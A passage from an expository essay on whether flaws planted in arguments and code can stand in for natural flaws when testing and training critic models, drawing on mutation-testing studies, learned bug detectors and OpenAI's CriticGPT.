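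Occasionally a planted error corrected a natural one. This could also happen in arguments. For example, an edit that weakens a conclusion may repair an inference that was too strong, and a critic would be right to accept the edited version.

### Precision and how common flaws are

Reweighting and seeding concern recall. Precision also depends on what share of the texts are sound, and planted sets often have an unnaturally high share of flawed ones. For simplicity, suppose that each text is either flawed or sound, and that a critic flags 80% of flawed texts and 10% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 texts.

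| Share of texts with a flaw | Flawed texts flagged | Sound texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |

The critic is equally good in both rows, but more than two-thirds of its flags in the second row are false alarms. To reach 89% precision when only 5% of texts have a flaw, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.5%.

The effect can be large in clinical records. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study across five countries in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written clinical notes, while clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. If the clinicians were right, at most about a quarter of the notes the reviewer flagged had errors. The clinicians may have missed some errors, in which case the share could be higher.

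How common flaws are can also change which critic scores higher. Suppose a more cautious critic than the one above flags 50% of flawed texts and 2% of sound ones. When half the texts have a flaw, the first critic has the higher F1, a score that combines precision and recall, at 0.84 to 0.66. When 5% do, the cautious critic leads by 0.53 to 0.43. Critics can therefore rank differently by F1 on planted and natural flaws even when both kinds are equally hard to find. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting recall and the false-alarm rate separately, since neither depends on how common flaws are. Readers can then work out the precision for their own texts.

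Philosophical arguments may present the opposite problem. If 90% of the arguments in a collection are flawed, a critic that flags every argument has 90% precision. High precision would then not be evidence of skill unless the critic also had to identify the flaw.

### High scores from construction artefacts

A simple model shows how much construction artefacts could raise a critic's score. Suppose a share of the planted flaws has a trace that gives them away, and the critic catches all of those. It finds the rest only by understanding, at the same rate as natural flaws. A planted recall of 0.8 is then consistent with very different levels of skill:

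| Share of planted flaws with a trace | Recall on planted flaws | Recall on natural flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0 |

Artefacts can occur in every kind of planted flaw, so their effect belongs to the difficulty part of the gap, and reweighting doesn't reduce it. Planting more flaws doesn't help either if they all come from the same process.

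Researchers can test whether a critic relies on traces of planting by using sham edits, which rewrite sound passages in the planter's style without making them wrong. A critic that relies on traces will object to these too. Wang, Yuan and colleagues used sham edits in their test of subtle damage. The judging model rated the sound and sham-edited proposals as ties in all 40 comparisons for each of the three respects, which is good evidence that these edits alone did not affect its verdicts. Researchers would have to repeat the check on a critic trained on thousands of planted flaws, because it has had far more opportunity to learn their traces. Ebadian and colleagues warn that models trained on their own dataset may learn surface cues from its construction instead of methodological reasoning.

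Surface features can also lower a model's score. When models compared a sound experiment proposal with a tampered one, they often favoured the tampered version because it appeared more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice. The median edit changed only 2% of the text, but this was enough to add details that the models treated as signs of rigour. A low score may therefore reflect a preference for such details, which would lower scores on natural flaws only if those flaws come with similar details.

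### What each claim requires

Level agreement in the strict sense requires the mix and difficulty parts of the gap to add up to zero. This could happen by luck, if the planted set had an easier mix of kinds but harder flaws within them, but researchers can't rely on that. Once they have reweighted the planted scores, the weakest assumption that secures level agreement is that the differences in difficulty average out to zero across kinds, weighted by how common each kind is among natural flaws. Individual planted flaws don't have to resemble natural ones, and planted omissions that are too easy may offset planted local errors that are too hard. However, an offset for one critic may not hold for another with different strengths, so applying the same correction to new critics requires assuming that planted and natural flaws of each kind are equally difficult. The reweighting itself also requires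 that the natural proportions are right and that the planted set covers every natural kind.

For planted and natural flaws to rank critics in the same order, it is enough that, for any two critics, the difference between their gaps is too small to cancel the better one's lead on planted flaws. Critic A, from the first example, scores 0.83 on the planted mix and 0.48 on the natural mix. Critic B, which finds 70% of local errors and 50% of omissions, scores 0.68 and 0.58. A's score drops by 0.35 and B's by only 0.10. This difference of 0.25 exceeds A's planted lead of 0.15, so B ranks higher on the natural mix. If A had been at least as good as B on both kinds of flaw, no change of mix could have put B ahead.

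Some evidence suggests that rankings are stable, though it comes from planted flaws alone. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found essentially the same order of systems at every level of severity, from subtle errors to blatant ones. The size of a lead can still depend heavily on the kind of flaw. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, an AI reviewer called OpenAIReview found 47.3% of small planted errors in mathematical notation, against 45.8% for models simply prompted to review the paper, but it led by 10 to 18 points on errors in claims, reasoning and experiments. A benchmark made up only of notation errors would have shown the two as nearly equal.

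Training a critic on planted flaws improves its work on natural ones as long as its gains on some natural flaws outweigh its losses on others and any rise in false alarms doesn't cancel the benefit. The critic doesn't have to catch planted and natural flaws at the same rate, and the two kinds of flaw don't have to rank critics in the same order. Software testers rely on a similar idea, the coupling hypothesis, which holds that tests able to catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. Planted flaws that are much easier than natural ones could still help a critic a great deal if the same habit, such as checking whether a word keeps its meaning throughout an argument, helps with both.

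A difference between the planted and natural mixes of flaws can by itself reverse the result. Suppose training raises critic A's recall on local errors from 0.90 to 0.95 but lowers its recall on omissions from 0.20 to 0.15, because most of the planted examples were local errors. Its overall recall rises from 0.83 to 0.87 on the planted mix but falls from 0.48 to 0.47 on the natural mix. The developers would see an improvement and deploy a slightly worse critic. Planting more omissions might prevent this failure, but matching the natural mix does not guarantee transfer, as the arithmetic experiments in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* showed.

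## Artificial and real bugs in software

Only a test on natural flaws can show whether planted ones are equally hard to find, and software engineers have the longest record of such tests. Programmers keep a history of changes to their code, so researchers can recover accidental bugs and compare them with planted ones. Most of these comparisons concern test suites, which are sets of checks that run a program and compare its output with the right answer. Others concern models that look for bugs by reading code, and these models are closer to critic models.

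### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, a tool makes many altered copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change. The changes follow mutation operators, the mechanical rules described earlier. A typical mutant is the function `average_positive` with `n > 0` changed to `n >= 0`.

A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. A test that checks that the list 2, 4 gives 3 does not kill this mutant, because both versions return 3. A test that checks that 0, 4 gives 4 does kill it, because the mutant returns 2. A test suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it kills, which corresponds to a critic's recall on planted flaws.

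Some mutants contain no flaw. If the lists hold only whole numbers, changing `n > 0` to `n >= 1` never affects the result, so no test can kill the mutant. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and try to leave it out of the score, but no general procedure can identify every such mutant. Researchers often assume that a mutant is equivalent if it survives every test they have, so they may discard the subtlest bugs along with the harmless changes.

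Testers justify the method with two hypotheses. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write programs that are close to correct, so a few small changes would fix most faults. The equivalent claim about philosophy would be that a bad argument is usually a small edit away from a good one. The second is the coupling hypothesis described earlier, which implies that mutants can be useful even if they look nothing like real bugs, as long as the same tests catch both.

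The three claims about critics have counterparts in software testing. Level agreement holds if a test suite catches real faults and mutants at the same rate. Rank agreement holds if suites with higher mutation scores catch more real faults. The counterpart of training transfer is that adding tests to kill more mutants also makes a suite better at catching real faults.

### Mutants, hand-planted faults and real faults

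*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with faults planted by hand and with real faults. The real faults came from Space, a 5,905-line European Space Agency program with 38 known faults. The hand-planted faults were in the Siemens suite, seven much smaller programs in which ten people had tried to plant realistic errors. For each program, Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests and measured the share of mutants and the share of faults that each suite caught.

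On the program Space, the test suites caught an average of 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults. On the Siemens programs, the share of mutants they caught was 6 to 34 percentage points higher than the share of hand-planted faults. The hand-planted faults were apparently harder to find than real ones, even though their makers had tried to make them realistic.

Andrews and colleagues warn that experiments on the Siemens faults underestimate how well testing methods work. The makers' filter helps to explain this. They discarded about 38% of their initial faults because 350 or more tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. Xi and colleagues' filter for easy errors in research papers also leaves a harder set.

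The evidence has a large gap, because only Space had real faults and it is also much bigger than the other programs. Stronger tests for Space probably don't explain the results, since its tests killed mutants less easily than the other programs' tests did, but a single program isn't enough to settle the matter.

The close match on Space is also only between averages. The suites' scores ranged from 65% to 82% on mutants and from 53% to 97% on real faults, so some suites did far better on real faults than their mutation scores suggested. Namin and Kakarla later studied the same program and faults with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation. The two results are compatible, because suites can catch the same share of mutants and real faults on average even if the suites that catch the most mutants don't catch the most real faults.

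### The 357 real faults

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues made a much larger comparison, with 230,000 mutants and 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. They searched the programs' histories for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. Of 1,179 candidates, they kept the ones they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated edits. For each fault, they had versions of the program with and without the bug, and at least one test that a developer had added or strengthened to expose it.

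They first checked whether a suite kills more mutants once it includes such a test. It did in 362 of 480 cases (75%). The new test may have run code that no earlier test reached and killed the mutants there. But in the 258 cases where the suite's coverage (the share of code it runs) did not increase, it still killed more mutants in 153 (59%). Since adding a test can never reduce the number of mutants killed, it would help to know how often an arbitrary extra test increases it.

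In Just and colleagues' analysis, a real fault is coupled to a mutant (an artificial bug) if the test suite detects the mutant only after gaining a test that exposes the fault. They found that 73% of the real faults were coupled to at least one mutant. When the new test did not increase code coverage, it detected only about two more mutants on average.

The other 95 faults had no coupled mutant. Just and colleagues inspected them by hand and judged that better mutation operators could deal with 32, such as those where a programmer passed two arguments in the wrong order. They knew of no suitable operator for the remaining 63, about one in six of all the faults. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong algorithm that had to be changed or rewritten. Others involved code that should not have been there, or a call to a similar but wrong method. The standard operators don't plant these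 kinds of flaws, so reweighting can't account for them.

Just and colleagues then used automatic tools to write 35,141 test suites. For each fault, they compared the suites that caught it with those that missed it. To hold coverage fixed, they scored each pair of suites only on the mutants in code that both suites ran. The suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores for 182 of the 194 faults they could analyse. Across the five programs, a suite that caught the fault had an average chance of between 66% and 81% of outscoring one that missed it, where 50% would mean no relationship.

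### The dispute over the size of test suites

Two test suites can run the same code but contain different numbers of tests. A suite with more tests tends to kill more mutants and catch more real faults, so mutation scores may correlate with real fault detection even if they provide no information beyond the suite's size. The invented suites below illustrate this.

| Suite | Tests | Mutation score | Real faults caught, out of 10 |
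|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40% | 3 |
| B | 10 | 42% | 2 |
| C | 10 | 44% | 3 |
| D | 100 | 80% | 7 |
| E | 100 | 82% | 8 |
| F | 100 | 84% | 7 |

The correlation between mutation score and real faults caught is 0.98 across all six suites, but zero among the three small suites and zero among the three large ones. The mutation scores therefore wouldn't help anyone choose between suites of the same size.

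Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found a milder version of this pattern in 231 of the faults that Just and colleagues had collected and 68 faults from C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 test suites of random sizes from a large pool. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75, consistent with the earlier results. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

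The mutation score can be useful even when it correlates only weakly with fault detection. Suppose that suites in the top half by mutation score catch a certain fault 55% of the time, and suites in the bottom half catch it 45% of the time. The correlation between being in the top half and catching the fault is only 0.10, but a suite from the top half is ten percentage points more likely to catch it than one from the bottom half. Suites of the same size also tend to have similar scores, and a narrow range of scores can weaken a correlation.

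Papadakis and colleagues did find practical gains at the highest mutation scores. They compared the top 10% of test suites by mutation score with randomly chosen suites of the same size. The top suites were significantly more likely to catch 138 of the 231 Java faults, by an average of 11 percentage points, and 59 of the 68 C faults, by an average of 46 points. They found no evidence of a gain for the other 102 faults.

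The two groups therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Papadakis and colleagues accept that, among suites of the same size, those with higher mutation scores tend to detect more faults, and that writing tests to kill more mutants improves a suite. But they doubt that researchers can use mutants in place of real faults in experiments. Just and colleagues conclude that researchers can use mutants this way when comparing suites, but accept that some real faults have no coupled mutant. They also warn that shrinking a suite while keeping its mutation score the same may make it catch fewer real faults.

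Whether to hold test suite size fixed depends on the question. Someone choosing between two suites that take equally long to run needs to compare suites of equal size. A developer who adds tests to kill surviving mutants has no reason to remove the effect of the extra tests, because they are part of the improvement.

The number of complaints a critic makes is somewhat like the size of a test suite. If some critics make more complaints than others, scores on planted and natural flaws may rise together for that reason alone. Agreement between the two rankings would be more convincing if it held among critics that make the same number of complaints.

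### Which mutants resemble real faults

Papadakis and colleagues blame the weak correlations on the large number of irrelevant mutants. They measured how similarly each mutant and the real fault behaved across the tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. For half of the faults, at least one mutant had a similarity of 0.9 or more. But only about 1% of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5, so nearly all of the mutation score came from mutants that behaved differently from the fault.

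In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad examined which mutation operators produce useful mutants. They made 32,002 mutants for 144 real faults, changing only the lines that developers had edited to fix each fault. They called a mutant strongly coupled if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault, and for the same reasons. By this strict standard, 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled, and 51.03% of the faults had at least one such mutant.

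The 9.92% depends heavily on the operators used. One operator, which makes a function return a different value or object, produced 58% of all the mutants. Two of the operators with the best average coupling produced only 2 and 18 mutants, so their high rank may be due to chance. Gay and Salahirad found that dropping operators with poor coupling would remove 81% of the mutants while keeping a varied set of operators. Anyone planting flaws in arguments could test which kinds of edit resemble natural errors before making thousands of edits, but would first need a collection of natural errors.

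Removing poor mutants can bring average scores on mutants close to those on real faults. In *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, Luo, Moran and colleagues studied eight techniques for ordering tests so that developers learn about bugs sooner. They scored each technique by how early its ordering caught 357 real faults and over 35,000 mutants. On average, scores on mutants were about 20% higher than on real faults. After the researchers removed trivial mutants, and redundant ones that tests for other mutants would kill anyway, scores on mutants were about 3% lower than on real faults.

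A small average error is not enough to choose the best technique. Luo and colleagues found that, depending on the program, the techniques' relative performance on mutants might not match that on real faults. They suggest that mutants may be spread more evenly through the code than real faults, which could favour some test orderings over others. Their comparison is the closest parallel in testing research to ranking critics on a benchmark of planted flaws.

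### Detectors that learn from planted bugs

A test suite runs the program, so a planted bug's appearance can't help it. A model that reads code can learn what planted bugs look like, and the results for such models have been much worse. These detectors identify whether a function has a bug and where it is, but they don't write an explanation as a critic model does.

Before 2022, developers usually trained bug detectors by planting simple bugs in correct programs. These detectors could exceed 90% accuracy on new planted bugs, but their precision on real code was below 10%, and in one case it was 2%. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) tried to explain and reduce this drop.

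In one experiment, CuBERT, a language model for code, was trained to find variable misuse, in which a programmer types the name of one variable where another belongs. It was nearly perfect on a balanced test set with planted bugs. When real bugs replaced the planted ones, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. Precision dropped to 3% when a large amount of correct code was then added to reflect how rare bugs are in real programs.

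The loss in recall therefore came mostly from the bugs themselves, and the loss in precision mostly from their rarity. Every bug in these tests was a variable misuse, so in the weighted sums given earlier, the recall gap is a difference in difficulty within one kind of bug. It is far larger than the gap between mutants and real faults that Andrews and colleagues measured for test suites on Space.

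He and colleagues then trained detectors in two phases. In the first phase, a detector learned from about 150,000 functions with a planted bug and the same number of correct ones. In the second, it learned from a few hundred real bugs mixed with at least tens of thousands of correct functions, roughly the proportions in the projects the bugs came from. They compared this with other ways of training for two kinds of bug, variable misuse and wrong operators (such as a `<` that should be `<=`). The table shows how well the detectors could tell which functions had a bug.

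| Training | Variable misuse: precision | Variable misuse: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3% | 35% | 10% | 49% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 48% | 26% |
| Planted and real bugs mixed in one phase | 6% | 24% | 13% | 42% |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs in realistic proportions | 36% | 6% | 27% | 6% |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs in realistic proportions | 65% | 14% | 52% | 44% |

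Training in both phases (the last row) recovers much of the precision but loses some recall. The test set for variable misuse had 336 functions with a real bug and 61,539 without one. The detector trained only on planted bugs caught 119 of the bugs and raised about 3,350 false alarms. After both phases, it caught 46 and raised 25 false alarms. Recall fell less for wrong operators, from 241 of 491 bugs to 216, while false alarms fell from about 2,250 to 197.

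The other rows show what each part of the training contributed. Training on realistic proportions of buggy and correct functions raised precision even when all the bugs were planted, but recall fell to 6%. Using real bugs in the second phase raised precision and recall. Mixing planted and real bugs in one phase helped little, probably because the planted ones vastly outnumbered the real ones. Without planted bugs, the variable-misuse detector labelled every function as correct. Planted bugs alone could not produce a usable detector, but they made it possible to learn from a few hundred real ones.

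He and colleagues also ran the final detectors on the latest versions of other open-source projects and inspected 100 warnings of each type. Of the warnings about variable misuse, 50 were real bugs, 10 were code quality issues, such as unused variables, and 40 were false alarms. Of the warnings about wrong operators, only 6 were bugs and 80 were code quality issues. Precision on wrong operators is therefore 86% if quality issues count as correct warnings and 6% if they don't. Measuring the precision of a critic of arguments likewise requires deciding whether legitimate quibbles count as correct.

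These results are limited evidence about current critics. He and colleagues trained a small model on bugs that consist of one or a few wrong symbols, with a separate detector for each type of bug. A large language model is trained on a great deal of faulty and corrected code before it becomes a critic, so it may depend less on planted examples. Mahmud's general-purpose models caught the great majority of natural bugs in hardware code, which gives this some support.

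### Harder planted bugs

If planted bugs are too easy to detect, one possible response is to make them harder. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes BugFarm, a tool that plants bugs designed to escape learned detectors. BugFarm first uses a code model's attention weights to find the statements that least influence how the model represents a function. It then has a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, insert bugs only in those statements. Finally, it discards any version that no longer parses or in which the changed statements attract more attention than before.

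The researchers compared BugFarm's bugs with bugs from two other tools. LEAM learns its edits from real bugs in code repositories, and μBERT hides part of the code and has a language model fill in the gap. A detector trained on LEAM's bugs missed 42% of μBERT's bugs and 59% of BugFarm's. The gap was much smaller for some other detectors. One trained on real bugs missed 38.9% of BugFarm's bugs and 38.7% of μBERT's.

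Bugs that are harder to detect are not necessarily more like real ones. These comparisons tested the detectors only on planted bugs, so they can't show whether a detector that does well on BugFarm's bugs also does well on real ones. BugFarm also selects for one weakness, a model's tendency to overlook certain statements, and programmers have no reason to make their mistakes in those statements. Ibrahimzada and colleagues recommend using its bugs only to test detectors, because they expect that training on them would not help and might do harm.

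The same experiments also suggest that planted bugs from different tools resemble each other more than they resemble real bugs. Detectors trained on one tool's bugs were right about 69–78% of the time on another tool's test set, which mixed bugs with correct code. Detectors trained on real bugs were right only 49–58% of the time on planted-bug test sets, where guessing would give 50%. The planted bugs may share traces of the planting that detectors can learn. The detectors trained on real bugs may also have been poor in general, and a test on new real bugs would show whether they were.

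The researchers confirmed most of the bugs automatically by checking that at least one existing test failed on the altered program. They also asked three people to judge each of 300 changes that passed every test and say whether it was a bug. A majority judged 143 of these to be bugs, so passing all the tests was poor evidence that a change was harmless. Of the 900 individual judgements, 487 were "yes", 384 were "no" and 29 were "maybe".

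## CriticGPT, a code critic trained on inserted bugs

The small detectors trained on planted bugs did badly on real code and could not explain what was wrong with a function. In 2024 OpenAI used planted bugs to train CriticGPT, a much larger model from the GPT-4 family that reviews Python code written by ChatGPT and writes its criticisms in English. McAleese and colleagues tested it on both planted and natural bugs, so their study gives direct evidence on whether training on planted bugs transfers to natural ones.

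### Critiques of misleading summaries

CriticGPT followed an earlier OpenAI project on ordinary prose. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of stories, news and Wikipedia articles. One summary placed a story about a "King Steve" in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story was set in the video game Minecraft. The models learned by imitating human critiques of model-written summaries, so they trained on naturally occurring flaws. The researchers used planted flaws only for testing.

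Labellers wrote an honest summary of a passage and then a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. They also recorded the critique that would expose the flaw. Other labellers then looked for problems in the summaries, either alone or with eight model-written critiques to choose from. Those working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for those with the critiques.

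The main result was that labellers with help found about 50% more flaws, but people who see a long list of complaints may accept some bad ones. To help check for this, the writers of the misleading summaries judged the complaints that other labellers had made about those summaries. They accepted 71% of the complaints from assisted labellers and 73% of those from unassisted ones, so the extra complaints were not noticeably worse. Assisted labellers made 0.96 valid complaints on average, and unassisted labellers made 0.62.

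Saunders and colleagues also examined whether a model can explain the flaws it detects. They had a model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them. In one, the model picked the answer it rated less likely to have a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged how severe the valid complaints were, and the answer with the milder complaint won. If the model's ratings lead to better choices than its critiques do, it detects flaws that it does not explain.

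The ratings led to better choices for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle, while critiques led to better choices for addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap between spotting flaws and explaining them was about the same for small and large models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concludes that models detect some problems that they can't or don't put into words. Saunders and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that a model may recognise the style of a labeller who tends to write poor summaries and mark an answer down without detecting any particular flaw. This would be the same sort of shortcut as relying on a construction artefact.

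### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues hired contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, by their own account. Each contractor took a piece of code that ChatGPT had written and edited it to insert a subtle bug. In the paper's example, a function should return a list of `n` empty lists:

```python
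def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changes the last line to `return [[]] * n`. The result looks identical when printed, but it contains `n` references to the same inner list, so an item added to one appears in all of them. The contractor then writes an explanation of the bug as if they had caught it in a colleague's code.

The contractors also had to check that the bug was not too easy to find. They ran a critic on the edited code three times, and if it caught the bug every time, they made the bug trickier. This is a fairly mild filter. A bug that the critic catches 95% of the time would pass about 14% of the time, and one that it catches 70% of the time would pass about 66% of the time. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They twice replaced the critic with a newer one during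 the months of data collection, so an early CriticGPT could miss many of the bugs.

To check whether inserting bugs left other recognisable traces in the code, they trained separate models to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models did poorly, and larger ones did steadily better. The edits therefore left no trace obvious enough for a small model to use. Larger models may have improved by learning to find the bugs or to recognise traces of editing, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

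Next, the contractor who had inserted the bug compared four critiques of the edited code: three from models and the contractor's own explanation. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on overall quality and on features such as whether it caught the inserted bug, missed anything severe, or included a nitpick or an invented problem. Contractors tended to overrate their own explanations, though they sometimes preferred a model's critique.

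OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict the overall ranking a contractor would give, and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The method was similar to the one used for ChatGPT, and CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint. Most critiques in the training data were of code with inserted bugs, and a smaller number were of unmodified code.

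### Searching for longer critiques

McAleese and colleagues added a search step, called Force Sampling Beam Search, so that users could choose a balance between catching more bugs and raising fewer false alarms when running the critic, without retraining it.

The search makes the critic quote a passage of the code and comment on it. It samples four such beginnings, and the reward model keeps the best two. Each of these then has to quote a further passage, again with four samples, and this continues until there have been four rounds. The search produces 28 critiques in all and chooses the one with the highest total:

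total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. A length bonus of 0.1 per comment brings the totals to 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique ranks higher, but a bonus of 0.3 brings them to 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one does. McAleese and colleagues tried four bonus settings, which produced critiques averaging two to five comments, and used the setting that averaged four for most of their results.

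Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques achieved a better balance between comprehensiveness and false or trivial complaints than any setting of the search. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and had fewer nitpicks and invented problems than those CriticGPT produced by itself. But McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance would be best for producing training data. Finding out would require training assistants with the help of critics at several settings and comparing the results, which they considered too expensive.

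### Results on inserted and detected bugs

McAleese and colleagues used two test sets. One contained bugs that contractors had inserted, held back from training. The other contained the natural bugs described earlier, which raters had already caught in ChatGPT's answers. The natural bugs were less severe on average than the inserted ones, and people's critiques covered them more completely.

Other contractors, working without help, also critiqued the code in both sets. They could run the code and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught substantially more inserted bugs than these contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to the difficulty of the bugs and gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries.

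Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on detected bugs. On detected bugs, they also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimated that CriticGPT's training helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in compute (the amount of calculation spent on training) would have.

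The drop from over 80% to 63% is in the model's advantage over people, not in its recall. People did worse on inserted bugs, so that advantage would shrink on detected bugs even if the model caught the same share of both. Preference also depends on more than finding the bug. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes part of CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT to fewer nitpicks and invented problems.

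### How well the training transferred

ChatGPT had much more training than CriticGPT, which makes the two hard to compare. McAleese and colleagues therefore trained another version of ChatGPT on ordinary ChatGPT data for about as long as CriticGPT. Even without the search step, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on detected bugs. This is the study's clearest evidence that training on inserted bugs also helps a model find natural ones, at least those that people can catch.

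The CriticGPT researchers also trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and detected bugs, though the evidence is limited because GPT-4 did the scoring and the researchers did not run the human evaluation. They suspect the cause was noisier ratings, which make the reward model a worse guide for training. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary code was better, and agreed much more when they had a description of an inserted bug to compare the critiques with.

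If they are right, planted bugs helped CriticGPT because they gave raters something definite to agree on, whether or not the bugs resembled natural ones. Planted flaws might then help train critics of philosophical arguments, even if they look artificial, as long as raters agree on whether a critique has found them. The altered arguments of Epicurus suggest that raters would often agree about a reversed inference and less often about a false premise.

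CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. As a result, before the search step, it compared better with ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on detected ones. On detected bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of the production ChatGPT, though that model's extra training may also have contributed. Training can therefore make a critic worse at kinds of flaw that planters neglect, as with the earlier critic that improved on local errors but got worse at omissions. The search step made up for the lost coverage by making the critic write more comments.

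McAleese and colleagues also report a test on natural bugs that gets much less attention than their main results. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard programming-contest problems and paired one that passed all the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running any code. Critiques from an early critic, without the search step, did not significantly help them. Because the test suite had identified these bugs, they could include ones that people would overlook. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little compute, since finding the solutions had taken many samples and the critic wrote only one critique of each. This result is a reason not to assume that success on the detected bugs extends to subtle ones.

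To test whether the critic worked outside code, the researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not for coding tasks. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

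The 24% covers only answers that the critic had objected to, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic objected to a quarter of the answers, the 24% would amount to only 6% of all of them. A critic that picks out faulty answers is still useful, but these figures don't show that it finds four times as many errors as a second reader. Contractors may also be quicker to lower a rating when they have just read a confident complaint. OpenAI could have measured this effect by showing contractors plausible but false complaints about sound answers. It acknowledges in its post that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading an invented problem.

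The study therefore offers some evidence that a critic trained mostly on inserted bugs in code can find natural errors in other kinds of text. It is unclear how much of this ability came from the inserted bugs, because the base model had already learned a great deal about ordinary prose and the researchers did not report the same test on an untrained critic. They also acknowledge that inserted bugs are "quite different" from the natural errors of language models. They did not study bugs that are spread over many lines and hard to pin down in a single comment, as real bugs may be. An argument in which a definition gradually changes over several pages would have the same problem.

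### Later critics

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert subtle errors instead of having contractors do it, hoping the errors would be closer to those models make on their own. The FormalRx project did this for mathematical statements, and the training helped with natural errors in most comparisons.

Research on software agents, which repair bugs instead of writing critiques, offers evidence about which planted bugs are useful for training. *BuggyMLE* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix bugs inserted into machine-learning code, then tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. Training on bugs of all difficulties made the model fix significantly more of these problems, while training only on easy bugs or only on hard ones made it fix fewer than it did before training. Discarding easy flaws may therefore suit a test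 better than a training set. The tested models were also worst at fixing the inserted bugs rated most realistic, which suggests that scores on less realistic bugs are too optimistic.

Another option is to collect errors that models make by accident. *BugPilot* (2025) has software agents add features to existing code and keeps the cases where the agents break something. These bugs had a more natural mix of types than bugs inserted on purpose. A model trained on them to repair code did 2% better than one trained on deliberate bugs, with half as many training examples. The approach depends on existing tests to reveal the bugs. Someone could have a model write many philosophical arguments and keep the faulty ones, but expert readers would have to find the flaws.

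Many recent critics are trained without planted flaws. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward a critic when its feedback helps another model correct its code. This reward needs neither human raters nor a record of the bug. *Critique-RL* (2025) first trains the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, then to write critiques that lead to a correct revision. These two stages correspond roughly to spotting and explaining flaws, which Saunders and colleagues compared.

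These methods need a way to check the revised answer. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains its critic on the results of running code, so it needs an executable test for every training problem. The critic helped a code-writing model reduce all seven types of error the researchers counted, with the largest relative reductions in errors such as calling a library incorrectly (34%) and crashes while running (28%). The researchers note that tasks such as writing documentation would require a substitute for the tests. Philosophical arguments have no equivalent of a test suite, so this way of avoiding planted flaws is much harder to apply to them.

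Critics can also learn from records of real work. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes small critics that guide software agents after training on the agents' own attempts at Python tasks. On a benchmark of 300 tasks in nine other programming languages, this guidance helped each of two agents solve about six more tasks, a gain of 2 percentage points. The training transferred to related tasks, but the gain was small.

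### False alarms in later critics

Reinforcement learning can make a model raise more or fewer false alarms, depending on the reward. *PreciseCoder* (2026) measured how often debugging models left correct programs unchanged. They did so less often after training with a reward based only on unit tests (short automatic checks of the code), and more often after training with a reward designed to encourage precise edits.

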